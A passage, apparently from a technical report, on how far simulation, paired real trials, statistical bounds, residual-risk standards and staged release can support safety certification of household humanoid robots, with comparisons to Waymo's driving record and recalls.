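There is evidence that simulators are improving, and that a maker could simulate each customer's home instead of every home in the world. Scanning the homes of the first 10,000 buyers by Jain and colleagues' method, at 20 minutes each, would take about 3,300 hours, or a year's work for two people. *WorldComposer* (2026), which builds simulated variations of real scenes, reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates over three tasks, with the simulated rates close to the real ones as well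 as in the right order. The fault that threw the can can also be fixed. A later version of PhysX uses a smaller threshold, and in the corrected engine the ranking of five policies matched their ranking on a real robot.

Such improvements do more to make simulated success rates credible than simulated injury estimates. A video scan captures the shape and appearance of a kitchen, but Jain and colleagues used the simulator's default contact settings and left users to estimate how heavy objects are. Their tasks involved only rigid objects. A robot could measure some of the missing values itself, for example by pressing on a sofa cushion or sliding a mug along the worktop, but it would be unethical to measure how a two-year-old's ribs respond in the same way.

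A scan of a home can also go out of date quickly. A street map stays useful for months, but a kitchen scanned on Monday may have a high chair in the doorway on Tuesday. Certification must come before the sale, but a maker can scan a home only once it has a customer. A scan could still support a check at delivery, in which the robot must complete its chores safely in a simulation of that home before the maker switches it on.

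## Combining simulated and real trials into one statistical bound

A maker can correct for a simulator's errors by running some situations both in reality and in simulation, measuring the simulator's average error, and adjusting the results of a much larger number of simulated runs. This works well for frequent events, such as a robot dropping a mug. But for injuries, which a household humanoid must almost never cause, the resulting bound on the injury rate is no better than the real trials would give alone.

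### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues call their method SureSim. In its simplest form, the estimate of the robot's real performance is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ f + (1/n) × Σ (Y − f)

Here f is the score of a simulated run and Y is the score of a real one. The sum over f is the average score in N simulated runs. The sum over Y − f is the average difference between the real and simulated scores in n paired trials.

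Suppose a robot puts mugs in a cupboard in 1,000 simulated runs and succeeds in 78% of them. Engineers also run 20 paired trials, in which the real robot succeeds 15 times (75%) and the simulated one 17 times (85%). The simulated success rate is 10 points too high in the paired trials, so the estimate for the real robot is 78 − 10 = 68%.

The estimate is lower than the 75% from the real trials because those 20 situations were probably easier than usual. The simulated robot succeeded in 85% of them, compared with 78% across the 1,000 runs. The easier situations probably raised the real robot's success rate too, and the formula corrects for this.

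The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the simulator is, as long as all the situations are random draws from the same population. Its precision depends mostly on how much the difference between reality and simulation varies from pair to pair. Suppose that in 20 paired trials, the real robot failed twice where the simulated one succeeded, and the results matched in the other 18. The differences then have a variance of 0.09, while the real results have a variance of 0.19. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the 20 real trials alone. Without the simulator, the maker would need roughly 40 real trials to get the same precision.

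A million simulated runs would barely improve on 1,000, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 pairs.

### How many trials SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single image. They also simulated up to 2,100 other objects from the RoboCasa collection. The robot earned partial credit for grasping an object and a full point for putting it in the right place. Each estimate used 60 paired evaluations.

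One policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, scored about 0.25 on the wider range of objects. Adding 700 simulated evaluations narrowed the width of the 90% confidence interval for its score from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For π0, a general-purpose policy fine-tuned on seven objects, the reduction was over 20%. Simulated and real scores had to match well pair by pair, so the team used the same random seed for both and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions.

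The saving disappeared when the task became easier. In the first π0 test, objects started in one of four positions, and the fourth was harder than the others. When the team left out the fourth position, the real score rose to 0.98 and the correlation between paired scores fell from 0.59 to −0.05. The variance of the real scores was then only 0.014, while the variance of the differences between real and simulated scores was 0.029. The simulated runs therefore added more noise than they removed, and none of the SureSim variants beat the real trials alone.

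That case is the closest to safety certification. A robot safe enough to certify injures almost nobody, so its results in real trials hardly vary, which leaves very little variation for simulation to explain.

Other ways of combining the data have weaker guarantees. In tests on artificial data, Badithela and colleagues found that control variates could give narrower intervals, but these missed the true value too often as the number of simulated runs grew. *X4Val* (2026) replaces the paired simulation with a learned predictor, but its guarantee holds only for large samples, which for injuries would have to include many injured people.

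### Using simulators to place bets

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) show how to use simulators without pairing simulated trials with real ones. They treat each possible value of the robot's failure rate as a claim and bet against it with imaginary money.

Take the claim that a robot drops the mug in half its attempts. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and places a bet before each real trial. Afterwards the wealth changes as follows:

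new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(y − m))

y is 1 if the robot drops the mug and 0 if it doesn't, m is the claimed rate (here 0.5), and λ is the stake. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. A wealth of 20 is therefore enough to reject the claim at 95% confidence. Repeating this for every rate from 0 to 100% leaves a set of rates that the bettor could not reject, and these form the confidence interval.

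The bettor uses the simulators only to choose the stake. If they predict that the robot drops the mug 10% of the time, the bettor might stake λ = −1.5, betting that the robot won't drop the mug. Each clean trial multiplies the wealth by 1.75, and each drop multiplies it by 0.25. Six clean trials in a row bring the wealth to about 29, so the bettor rejects the claim.

If the simulators had wrongly predicted a 90% drop rate, the bettor would have staked λ = +1.5 and lost three quarters of its wealth at each clean trial. The test would not have rejected the claim and the interval would have stayed wide, but it would still have contained the true rate with the promised confidence. Bad simulators increase the number of real trials needed but don't invalidate the bound, because only real outcomes change the wealth. Testers can also check the interval after every trial and stop when they like, which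 would invalidate many ordinary tests.

Chen and Weng use a bank of simulators and give more weight to those that have predicted the real outcomes well so far. They tested the method on artificial data and on three robots: a Unitree G1 humanoid following joystick commands, a wheeled robot with an arm locating small targets, and a four-legged robot withstanding blows from a swinging 500-gram steel ball. The method's intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. The difference was 32% with 30 trials or fewer and 10% with 10 or fewer. These averages leave out SureSim because only the humanoid test had the paired trials it needs.

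For two of these robots, which had no matching simulator, Chen and Weng gave the bettor a set of artificial distributions, each reduced to an average and a variance. The intervals still narrowed, so the benefit comes largely from a reasonable guess at the average result. A narrow interval from this method is good evidence about the robot but little evidence about whether a simulator's physics is right.

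The formula also shows how much betting can help with rare harm. Suppose all n real trials are clean. The best possible bet against a claimed harm rate m is λ = −1/(1 − m), and it multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m) each time. After n trials the wealth is

1/(1 − m)ⁿ

which reaches 20 when m is about 3/n. That is the rule of three. Even if every simulator correctly predicted no harm, the bound would be no lower than the one that n clean real trials already give.

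### Assuming a limit on the gap

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, bound the real failure rate using simulated trials alone. They assume that the real rate exceeds the simulated one by at most a known amount, α, and add α to the bound from the simulated runs.

If a million simulated runs produce no failures, the bound on the simulated failure rate is 0.0003%. With an allowance α of 1% for the gap between simulation and reality, the bound on the real rate is 1.0003%, and another billion runs would not bring it below 1%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the α the maker assumed. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α may be challenging. They tested the method by changing how much a simulated robot's starting position varied and treating the changed simulation as reality. The bound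 held whenever the true gap was no larger than α.

They also describe an error that a maker could easily commit by accident. If it tests 20 versions of its software and submits the one with the best result, that result is partly luck. In the worst case, when all the versions are equally good, a 95% bound calculated separately for each version holds for the chosen one only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. The remedy is to require a higher confidence level for each version. With 20 versions, this doubles the number of failure-free trials needed, from about 3/m to 6/m for a target rate m. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the maker tested.

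### Why clean simulated runs don't lower the bound

To see what simulation can add for rare harm, consider one household task in a randomly chosen situation. Harm can happen in two ways. Either the simulator predicts it for that situation, or it doesn't and the result is a missed failure. So

P(harm) ≤ P(simulator predicts harm) + P(missed failure)

Simulated runs alone can estimate how often the simulator predicts harm, and a million clean runs make that probability tiny. Only paired trials can show how often the simulator misses a failure. If the true rate of missed failures is m, the chance of seeing none in n paired trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest m that is still compatible with a clean record at 97.5% confidence satisfies

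(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.025, so m ≈ 3.7/n

Vincent and colleagues' formula for the failure probability gives the same result when there are no failures. Each of the two bounds uses a 97.5% confidence level so that, even with a 2.5% chance of error in each, their sum holds with at least 95% confidence.

For a million clean simulated runs and 1,000 clean paired trials, the result is

P(harm) ≤ 0.00037% + 0.37% ≈ 0.37%

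The 1,000 real trials alone would give a bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence, so including the simulator makes the bound slightly worse. Dividing the 5% error probability differently between the two bounds brings the total close to 0.3%, but never below it. A paired trial in which nobody gets hurt can't contain a missed failure, whatever the simulator predicted, so it provides the same evidence as a clean real trial.

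A program that always printed "no harm" without simulating anything would also have produced a million clean runs and no missed failures in 1,000 clean real trials. These data are therefore not enough to tell such a program from an excellent simulator.

A bound of 0.37% means up to one injury in 270 tasks. The illustrative target is one serious injury per million hours, which is one in ten million tasks if the robot does ten tasks an hour. The bound is therefore 37,000 times too high, and meeting the target this way would take about 37 million clean paired trials.

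Simulation lowers the bound when failures are common and the simulator predicts them. Suppose the real robot drops a mug in 20 of 1,000 paired trials, the simulator predicts all 20, and it predicts drops in 2.1% of a million other simulated runs. The real trials alone put the drop rate below about 2.9%. The combined bound is about 2.5%, with 2.13% for drops the simulator predicts and 0.37% for drops it might miss.

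Checking separately that the simulator agrees with reality doesn't solve the problem. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a check for automated cars. In its example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near miss. The simulator fails the check because it requires 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, and the data give only 83%.

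The check is useful for near misses but not for rare harm. Zhao and colleagues warn that when failures are rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, so the check may approve a simulator that also misses them. More simulated runs reduce the random error in the simulated rate but not the simulator's bias. Zhao and colleagues also consider simulated failures that never happen on the road tolerable, but missed hazards catastrophic. A check that treats both errors alike doesn't account for that difference.

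### Concentrating trials where harm is likely

One way to get a lower bound is importance sampling, which tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects the estimate for this. Mahboob and colleagues point out that in robotics this usually means using the simulator only to help choose which real trials to run.

Suppose a toddler is within reach in one of every 1,000 tasks, and the maker runs all 1,000 paired trials with a toddler dummy within reach. If all are clean, the robot harms a toddler in at most 0.3% of the tasks where one is within reach, or three in a million tasks overall. That bound is a thousand times lower than before.

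As with cars, the calculation also assumes that the maker knows how often each dangerous situation occurs. It covers only harm to toddlers within reach, so it leaves out harm to an older person in the next room whom the robot fails to help.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, show how a learned model can pick out risky situations for training. They draw the candidate situations from fixed lists, such as 10,000 scenarios for a real robot arm, so they can calculate how likely each one was to be chosen, but no such list exists for homes.

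Better statistics don't remove the assumption. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) provides bounds that are valid for a limited number of weighted samples, but they account only for random sampling error, not for errors in the assumed frequencies. According to *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025), in practice nobody explicitly knows the real distribution, or even the simulator's exact distribution.

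### Measuring force and near misses

A maker can also record how close each trial came to causing harm. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) defines a safety margin for contact force that is positive below the allowed limit, zero at the limit and negative above it. A force reading shows whether the robot reached 40% of the limit or 95%, which is lost if the maker records only that nobody got hurt.

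Measuring force instead of recording only a yes-or-no outcome makes paired trials much more informative. If the simulator predicts 90 N and the dummy registers 110 N, engineers learn that the simulator underestimated the force by 20 N, without anyone being injured. Thirty such pairs could reveal that it consistently underestimates force, which 1,000 yes-or-no pairs with no failures might not.

Estimating an injury rate from force readings requires extrapolation. Car researchers use extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the most extreme measurements and extends it to events nobody has observed. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that near misses alone don't show how likely a crash is, and describes a study that used extreme value theory to estimate crash risk on major roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Towards more efficient quantitative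 safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews similar work on predicting collision rates from measurements of ordinary driving.

For a robot, suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks involve a contact above 100 N, and these contacts exceed 100 N by 15 N on average. The limit is 280 N, twice ISO's figure for sustained force on an adult's chest. If large forces become rarer at a constant exponential rate, then

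P(force > 280 N) = 0.05 × e^(−180/15) ≈ 0.0000003

or three in ten million tasks. But the curve may fall more slowly. A slightly heavier tail with the same average excess gives

P(force > 280 N) = 0.05 × (1 + 0.2 × 180/12)⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00005

or five in 100,000, about 160 times as often. Fifty contacts are too few to tell reliably which curve is right, so the maker's choice of curve could decide whether the robot passes.

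The method also assumes that injuries are extreme versions of the events in the data. This is plausible for cars, where a slightly smaller gap turns a near miss into a crash, and for a robot that presses too hard while handing over a cup. But a fall caused by a failed motor is not an extreme version of a handover, and heart pills left within a child's reach can cause harm without any force from the robot. Even for contact injuries, the result depends on the injury limit, and existing limits come from healthy adults. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* notes that force-based safety guarantees depend on their models of contact and injury.

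### Measuring the gap

The maker could instead try to justify a value for α. To meet the illustrative target at ten tasks an hour, α could be at most one in ten million tasks. Showing this with paired trials would take the same 37 million clean trials as before, so a useful α has to come from other knowledge about the simulator.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates the gap between simulation and reality from data and extends the estimate to untested states. The guarantee depends on constants that limit how quickly behaviour can change between neighbouring states, which suits a vehicle on a dry road better than a robot hand. A finger 2 mm too far left may miss a mug's handle and knock the mug over, so the constants would have to be very large, and so would the bound.

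*Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) breaks the system into parts, measures how far each part's simulation differs from reality, and carries these errors through the system to bound its failure rate. The resulting bounds were larger than safety applications typically require, but they could still help decide, for instance, whether a system is ready for expensive real tests. A humanoid's maker could measure the motors, cameras and grip separately, but would also need to measure how people react to the robot.

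Zhao and colleagues argue that trust in a simulator must also depend on how good its physical models are and how carefully engineers developed it. They suggest a Bayesian calculation that would start with a degree of belief based on this prior knowledge and update it with test results, but they leave the method for future work. For rare injuries, most of the confidence would come from the initial belief, because the tests would contain almost no failures to contradict it.

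### Trials in one home and risk in another

All these bounds assume that the trials are independent draws from the conditions in which the robot will work. Meeting this assumption takes effort even in a laboratory. For one of their tests, Mahboob and colleagues switched the robot off and on and let it cool for at least a minute before each trial. They list the assumption as a limitation of their method.

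Trials in the same home are not independent if the danger lies in the home. Suppose a maker runs 1,000 trials without a failure, 100 in each of ten homes. If a raised threshold in the kitchen doorway is what makes the robot fall, the maker has tested only ten doorways. With 95% confidence, the results show only that fewer than 26% of homes have such a hazard. One trial without a failure in each of 1,000 homes would lower that bound to 0.3%, so an assessor should count homes as well as trials.

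Even a bound from 1,000 randomly chosen homes limits only the average harm rate across homes. A rate of 0.3% per task could mean that every home has a small risk, or that in one home in 330 the robot hurts someone every time it does the task. A family can't tell from the certificate how risky the robot is in its own home.

The simulator's usefulness also depends on the test conditions. When Badithela and colleagues left out one of four starting positions, the simulator saved none of the real trials instead of a fifth, although the robot, objects and software were the same. A correction measured in one set of kitchens may therefore be wrong for kitchens with darker worktops or narrower shelves.

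*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a method for testing new software on data from the place where the robot will work. The method starts with a policy that already operates safely there, and approves a replacement trained in simulation once the upper bound on a measure of harm from the replacement, such as the number of collisions, is low enough. The test remains valid however often the maker checks the results. In a new home, a remote operator might serve as the safe starting policy.

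This could work for events such as bumps and spills, which happen often enough in one household to give useful data. It can't establish a serious-injury rate for that household, because the target requires about 3 million hours without a serious injury. A single robot working eight hours a day would need more than 1,000 years to reach that.

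## Residual risk: arguing about conditions nobody tested

A statistical bound covers only conditions like those in the trials behind it. Household humanoids will also meet situations that nobody simulated or staged, and a safety case has to deal with that risk too. Carmakers have the same problem, and their main guide to it is ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality".

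### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

An older car standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a brake controller that stops responding. ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even when they work as designed. Koopman and Widen (2024) give two reasons this can happen in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Engineers may have left something out of the specification, such as what to do when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Or the technology may not be good enough, as when low sun blinds a camera. Both can happen in homes. A robot that pours bleach into a lemonade bottle may be following its specification, and one that knocks over a clear glass may not have detected it.

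The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. The four resulting groups are known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Developers aim to shrink the two unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Engineers shrink the known unsafe group by changing the design or excluding a scenario from the operational design domain (ODD), then testing the result. To shrink the unknown unsafe group, they first have to find the scenarios in it through road driving, expert analysis or simulations that combine conditions at random. Each scenario they find moves into the known unsafe group, so a growing list of known hazards, like the one Waymo's review of test drives produced, may mean that the search is going well.

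The size of a group depends on how often its scenarios occur. A thousand bizarre accidents that together happen once in a billion hours matter less than a single accident that happens every week.

Random simulation can find dangerous combinations of conditions its designers modelled, such as a wet floor, a glass table and a child behind the robot, but it cannot find a hazard they left out. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 21448 relies on developers being able to make the specification complete enough before release. That is hard to do for a car, and it is doubtful for a household robot because it takes open-ended requests in unfamiliar homes.

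### How much remaining risk to accept

A system can pose some risk even when it behaves exactly as specified (*Risk Management Core*, 2023), so developers need a criterion for how much risk to accept. The car industry mostly uses two such criteria.

One criterion for acceptable residual risk is the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 counts a risk as unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the circumstances, so assessors have to use judgement rather than a numerical threshold. The other criterion is a positive risk balance, meaning that automated cars cause less harm than human drivers. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links this idea to a 2017 report by a German ethics commission. A positive risk balance is easier to test if there is data on the harm human drivers cause.

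In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) found that the UN's lane-keeping regulation and the EU's 2022 regulation both treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than it would be with a competent and careful human driver. Neither regulation defines risk. Nolte and colleagues favour a relative standard like this over requiring zero risk, since an extremely cautious car would be of little use.

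Carmakers also tend to judge hazards one at a time, according to Koopman and Widen, and ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks. Suppose a humanoid has 50 hazards, each of which causes one serious injury per 20 million hours. Each looks negligible, but together they cause 2.5 serious injuries per million hours, which is over the illustrative target of one per million. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks.

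The main objection to a positive risk balance is that a better average can hide new harm to particular people. Suppose a group of households has ten serious injuries a year, nine to adults doing chores and one to a child. After they buy robots, the total falls by 40% to six, but injuries to children triple to three. All of the benefit goes to the adults, who chose to buy the robots.

Koopman and Widen describe similar problems with robotaxis. Of 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. Some concentration there is unsurprising, because the district has unusually many emergency calls. In another case, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged the person while pulling over. Koopman and Widen accept that human drivers make such mistakes too, but a good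 average record doesn't make it reasonable to leave the fault in place. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, also looks for harm linked to a specific behaviour or defect, and has not historically weighed that harm against the vehicle's overall record.

There is also a good argument for judging robots by their average safety. Waymo cites RAND modelling that found releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. An assessor could require better average safety and also set a maximum risk for toddlers, frail older people and visitors.

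### Estimating the unseen

Both criteria require a developer to say something about situations missing from its data. One way to do this goes back to the Second World War, when Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good were trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate uses the number of things that have turned up exactly once:

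P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about f₁/n, where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose robots log 10,000 hours in homes, and 40 kinds of situation, such as a parrot landing on the robot's arm, each appear in only one hour. The chance that the next hour includes a new kind is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

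This works because the next hour of operation, like an hour removed at random from the log, is compared with all the other hours. The removed hour has a 40 in 10,000 chance of containing a kind of situation that appears nowhere else in the log, so the next hour has nearly the same chance of containing a new kind.

A rate of 0.4% means one new kind of situation every 250 hours, or about once a month for a robot working eight hours a day. If 1X's first 10,000 robots all started on the same day, about 320 of that day's 80,000 hours would contain a situation missing from the log. The rate would then fall as the log grew.

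Most new situations are harmless, so a safety claim should count only new kinds of failure. If five of the 40 situations were failures, the estimate would be 0.05%, or one new kind of failure every 2,000 hours. If none were, the estimate would be zero, but the upper bound from the rule of three would still be 3 in 10,000.

Developers usually check their results as they go, which invalidates an ordinary confidence bound. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with the kind of imaginary betting that Chen and Weng used for robot trials. The bettor wins money when a session reveals no new kind of failure. Early sessions reveal many new kinds, which would bankrupt a single bettor, so the method divides the money among bettors who start at different times. Testing can stop once their total wealth is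 high enough to reject the claim that new kinds of failure are still too common.

When Li and colleagues applied this method to records of AI coding assistants at work, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. A household humanoid needs a much lower threshold. To show that the chance is below one in a million per hour, the method needs about 3 million hours without a new kind of failure, the same number the rule of three gives.

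### What the estimate needs from the data

The logged hours must be a random sample of the use that the claim covers. If they differ from that use in a known way, Li and colleagues correct for the difference with weights, as in importance sampling. But weights can't correct for a log that includes no homes with toddlers.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a new kind before they see the data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much this matters, using recordings from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. Splitting 14 activities into 78 finer states, based on the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement, increased the share of the data in states with few examples. With still finer states, about 95% of the data was in states with fewer than five examples. A robot maker could lower its estimate by doing the opposite. If it filed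 a parrot, a cat and a crawling baby under "moving obstacle", three situations each seen once would become one situation seen three times.

Every failure must also have some chance of being found. Li and colleagues allow an AI model to label most sessions, but only if people check a random sample that could include any failure. In their experiment, this cut the number of sessions people checked from about 3,000 to 900, but raised the total number of sessions needed to about 8,900.

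The estimate also ignores severity, so a new way of dropping laundry counts as much as a new way of falling on a child. Pal and colleagues define a version that weights each state by its consequences, but nobody can weight an accident they haven't imagined. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't put an upper bound on expected harm if an extremely rare event could be arbitrarily bad.

Simulation makes it easy to misuse the method. If a maker runs ten million simulated chores and the last million bring no new kind of failure, the estimated chance that the next simulated chore will bring one is close to zero. That estimate does not cover real homes, which may contain things the simulator lacks, such as parrots.

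### What the road added

Waymo's record is the best available evidence of what real use can add. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, its cars had about 180 such crashes, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% lower.

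The comparison depends on how Waymo calculated the human crash rate. Waymo adjusted the rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raised it because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without the second adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, also studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles and found that the cars crashed less often than human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate only in Austin. Waymo's own later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they measure a different kind of crash over a longer period.

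Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated for cars, yet Waymo considers it too small to compare death rates in its cities. Because the total also combines many versions of the software, Waymo uses a safety case, rather than the road record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. The road record later shows whether that process worked.

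The injury comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after years of driving there autonomously. Within months, some cars had driven at speed through closed construction zones, which led to a recall, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self-driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*. It was the fleet's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and earlier recalls concerned flooded roads, stopped school buses, and collisions with gates and chains. Waymo paused its freeway rides, changed the system and began to resume the rides in late July.

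On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

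These incidents would not have changed Waymo's injury figures even if those figures had included freeways. The department acted on what it called "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo's strong evidence of a positive risk balance on city streets is compatible with the regulator's finding that a specific risk on freeways was unreasonable.

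By the summer, closed construction zones were a known unsafe scenario in ISO 21448's terms. Waymo had changed its system to handle them, but the November incidents showed that the zones still weren't safe. A fix that passes every test may fail on the road because the tests cover only some versions of the problem. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence from real use before classifying a serious hazard as known and safe.

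### Why homes have no such record

No household humanoid has a log comparable to Waymo's 271.3 million miles, which is about 11 million hours at 25 miles an hour. A fleet of 10,000 robots working eight hours a day would log that many hours in under five months, but the robots would already be in people's homes by then.

The injury count is harder to obtain. NHTSA requires operators of automated cars to report crashes, including ones with minor damage, and police records provide comparison figures for human drivers. The UN rules will require carmakers to report serious events. In the US, makers of household robots have to report dangerous defects, but no common form records every injury involving a robot.

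A useful incident report would give the software version, whether the policy or a person was in control, the chore, the objects involved and who was nearby. It would also need a follow-up some days later to catch delayed harm. Makers would have to publish the hours their robots worked, with separate totals for policy and human control, because injury rates can't be calculated without them.

Remote operators make the record harder to interpret. If an operator takes over just before a pan tips, the log may show a finished chore. Suppose the log shows five kinds of failure that each happened once in 10,000 hours, which gives an estimated 0.05% chance of a new kind of failure in the next hour. If operators prevented another 45 kinds that would each have happened once, the estimate for the policy alone should be 0.5%. Operators may also do the hardest chores themselves, so the policy is tested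 on easier chores than it would face alone.

To learn what would have happened without a takeover, a robot maker could start a simulation from that moment and let the policy continue, as Waymo did with its test drivers' interventions. Because simulators model contact poorly, this would work better for showing that the policy was about to walk into a table than for predicting how hard a pan would hit someone. Where the result is unclear, the cautious choice is to count the takeover as a failure.

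### Releasing robots in stages

A maker can build a record without exposing every customer at once by releasing the robot in stages. Waymo similarly starts on closed courses, then tests in phases on public roads, according to Paoletto. The stages below are illustrative, and no regulator requires them. All the numbers assume that the policy is in control. Any takeover counts as a failure unless a review shows it was harmless.

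| Stage | Who is exposed | Condition to start | Condition to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flats | Dummies only | Simulated and laboratory tests meet limits set in advance | A dummy registers a force above the injury limit |
| Adult volunteers | 100 homes without children or frail residents, with an operator watching | 10,000 hours in test flats without a fall | Any fall onto a person, or any injury that needs medical care |
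| Mixed households | 1,000 homes including children and older people, with an operator watching and no heat, blades or chemicals | 100,000 hours in volunteers' homes without a fall | Any serious injury, or the return of a fault the maker had declared fixed |
| General sale | Any home within the ODD | 3 million hours in mixed households without a serious injury | A serious injury rate above the target, or a repeated dangerous behaviour even if it has hurt nobody |

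The 100,000 hours would take 100 robots about four months at eight hours a day. If none of them fell, that would be enough to support the limit of one fall in 33,000 hours that the illustrative injury target could require. The 3 million hours would take 1,000 robots just over a year on the same schedule.

Those conditions are strict. A robot that only just met the injury target would have about a 5% chance of reaching general sale, and one ten times safer would have a 74% chance. A maker that wants to be reasonably sure of reaching general sale therefore needs a much safer robot than the target requires.

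A maker that stops a release should go back a stage until it has found and fixed the cause. Waymo's freeway service is an example. Waymo still tests on freeways, but with specialists behind the wheel, and driverless service can't resume in California until the company shows regulators that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A body outside the company set that condition. American makers of household humanoids have no such outside body, so they would have to appoint an independent panel and give it the power to stop the release.

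Software updates are the weakest part of the plan, because no maker will leave its policy unchanged for a year. After a small fix to one chore, the maker could repeat the simulated tests and run the new version in volunteers' homes for a few weeks. If it retrained the balance network, though, it would need to start again from the test flats.

Simulation would be useful at every stage. It could screen each new version before that version entered a home, replay takeovers, and generate variations on each new failure. Use in homes would reveal new situations to simulate.

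### People who didn't agree to a trial

A staged release makes residents and visitors the test population. The buyer can read and agree to the terms, but a two-year-old can't, and neither can a guest who learns about the robot only on arrival. Older people who depend on a relative may feel unable to refuse. Koopman and Widen raise a similar concern about robotaxi companies that kept testing in the Tenderloin, whose residents had little say in it.

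The usual reply is that releasing the robot to everyone at once would make more people test subjects, with less supervision. That is a good reason to prefer a staged release to an ordinary launch, but it doesn't show that the robots should be in homes at all. The argument that delay leads to avoidable deaths is also weaker than it is for cars. Authorities count the people killed and injured by human drivers, so the benefit of a safer car can be measured. Nobody has measured how many injuries a robot that folds towels would prevent. The case might be stronger for a robot that helps an unsteady person get out of bed, though that task also carries a greater risk of a fall.

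Some safeguards would make the trial easier to defend. The first participants should be adults who understand the risk and can leave without losing money, which rules out charging them $20,000. Visitors should be able to switch the robot to a safe resting position. Parents should know how many hours it has worked near children and with what results. The maker should pay for any injury without requiring the family to prove a defect.

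No amount of testing with adults shows how the robot behaves around a toddler, so the hardest choice remains. Either some children take part in a trial before the evidence is complete, or the maker excludes homes with children. An exclusion in the terms of sale won't stop a grandchild from visiting, so the robot would have to notice the child, put down what it was carrying and settle somewhere safe before the child reached it.

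## Narrower claims that simulation can support

Simulation works best on claims much narrower than overall safety in a home. For example, a maker can test thousands of times in simulation, without hurting anyone, whether a robot can settle somewhere safe before a child reaches it. The most reliable claims concern the robot's body, because engineers can check the physics on a test rig and the body's physical limits hold whatever the policy does.

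### Limits built into the body

NEO can lift 154 pounds, so its arms can probably push with close to 700 N, about five times ISO's 140 N limit for sustained force on an adult's chest. Holding a 3 kg stack of plates takes about 30 N. A maker that sold the robot only for putting away dishes could therefore cap the current to the arm motors, using a circuit or a small fixed program that the policy can't change. The cap would apply to every command the policy issued, including ones nobody foresaw.

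Choosing the cap takes some care, because the force depends on where the arm makes contact. A motor that delivers a torque τ pushes with a force of

F = τ / r

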